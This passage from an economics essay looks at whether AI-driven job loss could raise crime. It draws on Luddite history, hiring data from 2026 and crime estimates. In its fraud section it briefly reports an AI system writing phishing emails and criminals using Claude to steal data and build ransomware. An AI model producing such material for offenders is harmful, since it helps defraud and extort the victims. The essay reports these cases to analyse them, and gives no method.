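Weak unions partly explain why workers broke machines. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", and Binfield notes that large strikes were impractical for workers scattered among many small workshops. But organised workers broke machines too. In the late 1770s, Nottingham's stocking-makers had an association strong enough to help elect a member of Parliament. When Parliament rejected a bill to regulate their wages, they wrecked the houses of an employer who had testified against them and destroyed about 300 of his frames. The shearmen who attacked Wiltshire mills in 1802 also had a kind of union. Whether workers can win concessions peacefully seems to matter more than whether they are organised.

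Luddites also had fewer political options than workers do today. Few could vote, and in 1809 Parliament repealed an old law that had protected apprenticed workers in the woollen trades, despite years of campaigning by weavers. Petitions, one reportedly with more than 130,000 signatures, achieved almost nothing. Modern workers can vote against a government that ignores them, but some still turn to violence. French taxi drivers had votes and unions, yet they overturned and burned cars in 2015 while protesting against Uber. They feared for their livelihoods, though they were competing with other drivers who used an app, not with machines.

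Hunger made violence more likely but was not necessary for it. Food was expensive during the Luddite attacks of 1811 and 1812, and prices rose sharply again before the "Bread or Blood" riots of 1816, when crowds in eastern England demanded cheaper flour and an end to threshing machines. But in 1822, labourers in Norfolk and Suffolk broke threshing machines even though food was much cheaper than in 1816. Wages had fallen, work was harder to find and parish relief had become less generous, so labourers may still have struggled to afford bread.

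The explanation with the most consistent support is that workers resisted machines less when they had other work available. When spinning jennies, which spun several threads at once, reached Lancashire in the late 1760s, crowds burned some of them, but resistance soon faded because the growing cotton industry hired the people the machines displaced. Carding engines, which prepared wool for spinning, met more lasting opposition in the West Country than in Yorkshire, because carding was a specialist's whole trade in the West Country but only one of several tasks for Yorkshire's clothworkers. Farm labourers near manufacturing towns in 1830 had a similar advantage, because the machine that took their winter work could not do the jobs in town.

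## Would job loss caused by AI affect crime in the same way?

Few people have so far lost their jobs to AI. Instead, employers in the United States and France have hired fewer young people for work that generative AI, software that produces text, code and images, can do. Research on layoffs covers people who lost steady jobs, so it fits this situation poorly. No published study appears to have tested whether crime has risen more in places or occupations more exposed to generative AI, so any answer has to rely on evidence from older shocks to the job market.

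### What has AI done to jobs by late 2026?

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used its records on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. The paper found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with other occupations, mainly because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

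The 19 percent figure compares employment in two groups of occupations, so it isn't the share of these young people who are out of work. Employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others, and 0.89 ÷ 1.10 is 0.81. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers, and 11 people who would have become junior programmers take jobs in construction instead. The groups now have 89 and 111 workers, a gap of 20 percent, even though everyone has a job. Total employment is a better guide to how many people might turn to crime. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, it fell by 2 percent while employment in the whole sample grew by 6 percent. That left it about 7.5 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as the whole sample, and some of the missing workers may be studying or working at firms outside the sample.

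Researchers still dispute whether AI is responsible. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the research, call that diagnosis flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply in their revision that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms. They also concede that it shrinks when they control for education, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. They don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

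French figures show much the same pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent-contract hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop in the exposed occupations at about 75,000 hires a year. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 20.8 percentage points for young workers and 3.8 for older workers, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

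The number of permanent contracts that ended also fell among the same young people, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. Firms that use AI heavily therefore have about as many employees as other firms. Young people who already have a permanent job are more likely to stay in it, while those looking for one find fewer openings. Some of those looking will be on temporary contracts rather than unemployed.

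Canada is the exception. A Statistics Canada study released in November 2026 found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics reported that hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that, up to December 2025, employment generally grew whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Growth was weaker for younger and less educated employees, but Mehdi and Frenette could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States.

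The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen more in occupations highly exposed to AI, because people there took longer to find work, not because more of them lost it. But it measured the rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole cause. Young people are finding it harder to get hired in all three countries, but the findings differ on how much of this is due to AI. I think the evidence supports no more than a modest effect on entry-level hiring, and DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that researchers can't yet determine the total effect.

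Genre and Parpais analysed a survey of about 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France and found that the firms expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. If the firms are right, layoffs may still follow the slowdown in hiring.

### Would office workers turn to crime?

Industrial robots mostly replaced men in factories. Generative AI is better at office work, which women do more of than men. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* that about 4.5 million French employees hold the most exposed jobs, and that nearly 63 percent of them are women, compared with 49.5 percent of all employees. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff are the most exposed. Women commit far fewer crimes than men, so the same percentage increase in offending would mean fewer extra offences. Layoffs hardly raised women's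 arrests in Medellín, but robots did raise them in American counties.

If AI displaces graduates, their education would probably also limit the rise in crime. In Denmark, layoffs did not raise crime among graduates. Schooling made little difference to how laid-off Brazilian men behaved, but they averaged only about ten years of it, so Denmark is a better guide. Even if layoffs raised crime by the same percentage among graduates as among other people, the increase would mean fewer additional crimes per person, because graduates offend less to begin with.

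Not every exposed job requires a degree, however. Call centres employ many people without one, and displaced graduates may take jobs that less educated people would otherwise have had. The economists Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argued in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (2016) that this happened in the United States after 2000, when demand for highly skilled work weakened and graduates moved into less skilled jobs, pushing other workers into even less skilled jobs or out of work. If AI has the same effect, people whose jobs it cannot do will commit some of the resulting crime.

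Savings matter as well. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites work by Manning and Aguirre (2026) on which exposed workers could cope best with losing a job. They considered savings, age, transferable skills and the local job market, and found that most highly exposed American workers were fairly well placed to cope. About 6 million were not. They worked mainly in clerical and administrative jobs, and 86 percent of them were women, who seldom commit crimes.

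AI also differs from earlier automation in its effect on pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay had not adjusted as hiring had, so the falling wages that Gould and colleagues linked to crime have not yet appeared.

### Starting work in a bad year

Age is the strongest reason to expect more crime. People in their early twenties offend more than older adults, and the Brazilian layoffs affected younger men most. Someone who never gets hired also receives no severance pay and usually no unemployment insurance, though many can live with their parents.

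The closest precedent is leaving school during a recession. In *Crime Scars* (2018), Brian Bell, Anna Bindler and Stephen Machin compared young people in the United States and Britain who entered the job market when unemployment was high with those who entered when it was low. Those who started in a recession were more likely to have a criminal career, and the difference lasted long after the recession ended. An early criminal record could explain this. An unemployed 18-year-old may also learn to make money from crime while others that age learn a trade.

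College graduates who enter the job market during a recession usually recover their lost earnings. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that a typical recession cut Canadian college graduates' initial earnings by about 9 percent. The loss halved within five years and disappeared within ten, partly because graduates moved to better employers. Less educated people have a harder time catching up, and they are also the most likely to commit crimes.

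AI could do less harm than a recession, which reduces hiring in most occupations at once. Young Americans can still find work in occupations less exposed to AI, where employment of people their age has grown. But AI could do more harm than a recession, which is temporary, if firms permanently stop hiring beginners for certain jobs. Each year's school leavers and graduates would then face the same problem, and they might not be able to catch up in the usual way, by moving to a better job in the same field.

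### What if one million or ten million jobs disappeared?

Liang and colleagues found roughly one extra property crime arrest for every 60 jobs that robots eliminated, or one for every 40 in their figures for 2004 to 2010. The table applies those ratios to larger job losses, alongside the range from the studies of individual layoffs. It treats each figure as the increase in a single year.

| Basis of the calculation | One million jobs lost | Ten million jobs lost |
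|---|---|---|
| Layoff studies, 7 to 52 extra offenders per 10,000 workers | 700 to 5,200 offenders | 7,000 to 52,000 offenders |
| Robots, one extra arrest per 60 jobs | 17,000 arrests | 167,000 arrests |
| Robots, one extra arrest per 40 jobs | 25,000 arrests | 250,000 arrests |

If job losses from AI had the same effect as the estimates for robots, losing a million jobs would raise property crime arrests by 2 or 3 percent from their 2025 total, which would be hard to notice among ordinary yearly changes. Losing ten million would raise them by 19 to 29 percent. If recorded property crimes rose by the same proportion, the property crime rate would still be about 40 percent below its 2007 level.

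This calculation uses net job losses. If AI led to ten million layoffs and nine million of those people found new work, the first column would apply, not the second.

Research on unemployment offers a rough check on the robot figures. Ten million people are about 6 percent of the American labour force, so losing ten million jobs would raise unemployment by about 6 points. If each point raises property crime by 1 percent, the rate that best fits the recession after 2007, property crime would rise by about 6 percent. At Lin's estimate of 4 percent per point, it would rise by about 24 percent. The robot figures are therefore at the high end of what earlier downturns would suggest.

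These estimates could still be too low for a loss of ten million jobs. Most workers displaced by robots lost their jobs while other industries in their country were hiring, and most of the men in the Norwegian study were back at work within two years. If AI reduced hiring in many industries at once, people would stay unemployed for longer and more of them would run out of savings. The robot estimates also come from comparing counties, so they miss any effect that occurs in every county at the same time.

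Mass job loss would strain public budgets just when people needed help. If, for example, ten million people each received $400 a week for 26 weeks, their benefits would cost $104 billion, while governments collected less tax on wages. In Brazil, arrests jumped when benefits ran out. After a wave of permanent job losses, millions of people would run out of benefits within a few months of one another.

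On the other hand, AI might create new kinds of jobs, as earlier technologies did, and it might make goods cheaper. If prices fell by a fifth, a benefit of $400 would buy what $500 buys now. That would help less if rent stayed the same, because people who lost their jobs could still be evicted. Governments could also be more generous than usual. In 2020, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and burglary and larceny fell that year despite mass unemployment, though lockdowns must have contributed.

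If AI eliminated a million jobs, estimates based on robots would probably overstate the effect on crime, because AI seems likely to displace more women and graduates than robots did, and these groups commit less crime. Nobody has observed anything comparable to a loss of ten million jobs. Its effect would depend mostly on how long people stayed out of work and what they had to live on.

### Has AI made fraud more profitable?

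An accountant who loses a job to AI is more likely to know how to fake an invoice than how to break into a house. The robot figures leave out fraud, so they would miss this kind of crime. But losing an office job takes away access to the employer's accounts, which makes embezzlement harder.

AI has lowered the skill and effort that some frauds require. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary spam and personalised phishing emails, which try to trick the recipient into clicking a harmful link, on 101 people. About 12 percent of recipients clicked on the ordinary messages, compared with 54 percent both for messages by human experts and for messages that an AI system had researched and written by itself. In Becker's terms, someone with no talent for deception can now expect nearly the same return as an expert, with little effort.

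Real cases include both large thefts and crimes by inexperienced offenders. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were AI-generated fakes. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. It also described a criminal with little programming skill who had used Claude to build ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. These cases don't show that displaced workers are committing such crimes.

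AI may also replace some of the people who work for criminal gangs. The United Nations human rights office estimated in 2023 that gangs were holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams. Much of that work is typing messages to strangers, which a language model can do. Dell and colleagues found that job loss led to more killings in the parts of Mexico where traffickers needed local recruits. A fraud gang that relies on software needs fewer recruits, so it could steal more money while offering less work to the unemployed.

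### Can AI help the police?

Better detection would make crime less attractive in Becker's model, but the evidence on AI in policing is mixed and mostly predates generative AI. In Los Angeles, George Mohler and colleagues tested software that predicted where crimes would occur, switching at random between its maps and those of police analysts. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015) reports that patrols using the software's predictions reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent. The city's police stopped using the system in 2020.

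Predicting which people will be involved in violence has worked less well. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood (2016) studied a Chicago police list of 426 people whom an algorithm had rated most likely to be involved in a shooting. People on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people not on it, but police were more likely to arrest them for shootings. If police use such lists more widely while AI displaces workers, researchers who rely on arrest figures could mistake a rise in arrests caused by heavier policing for an effect of unemployment.
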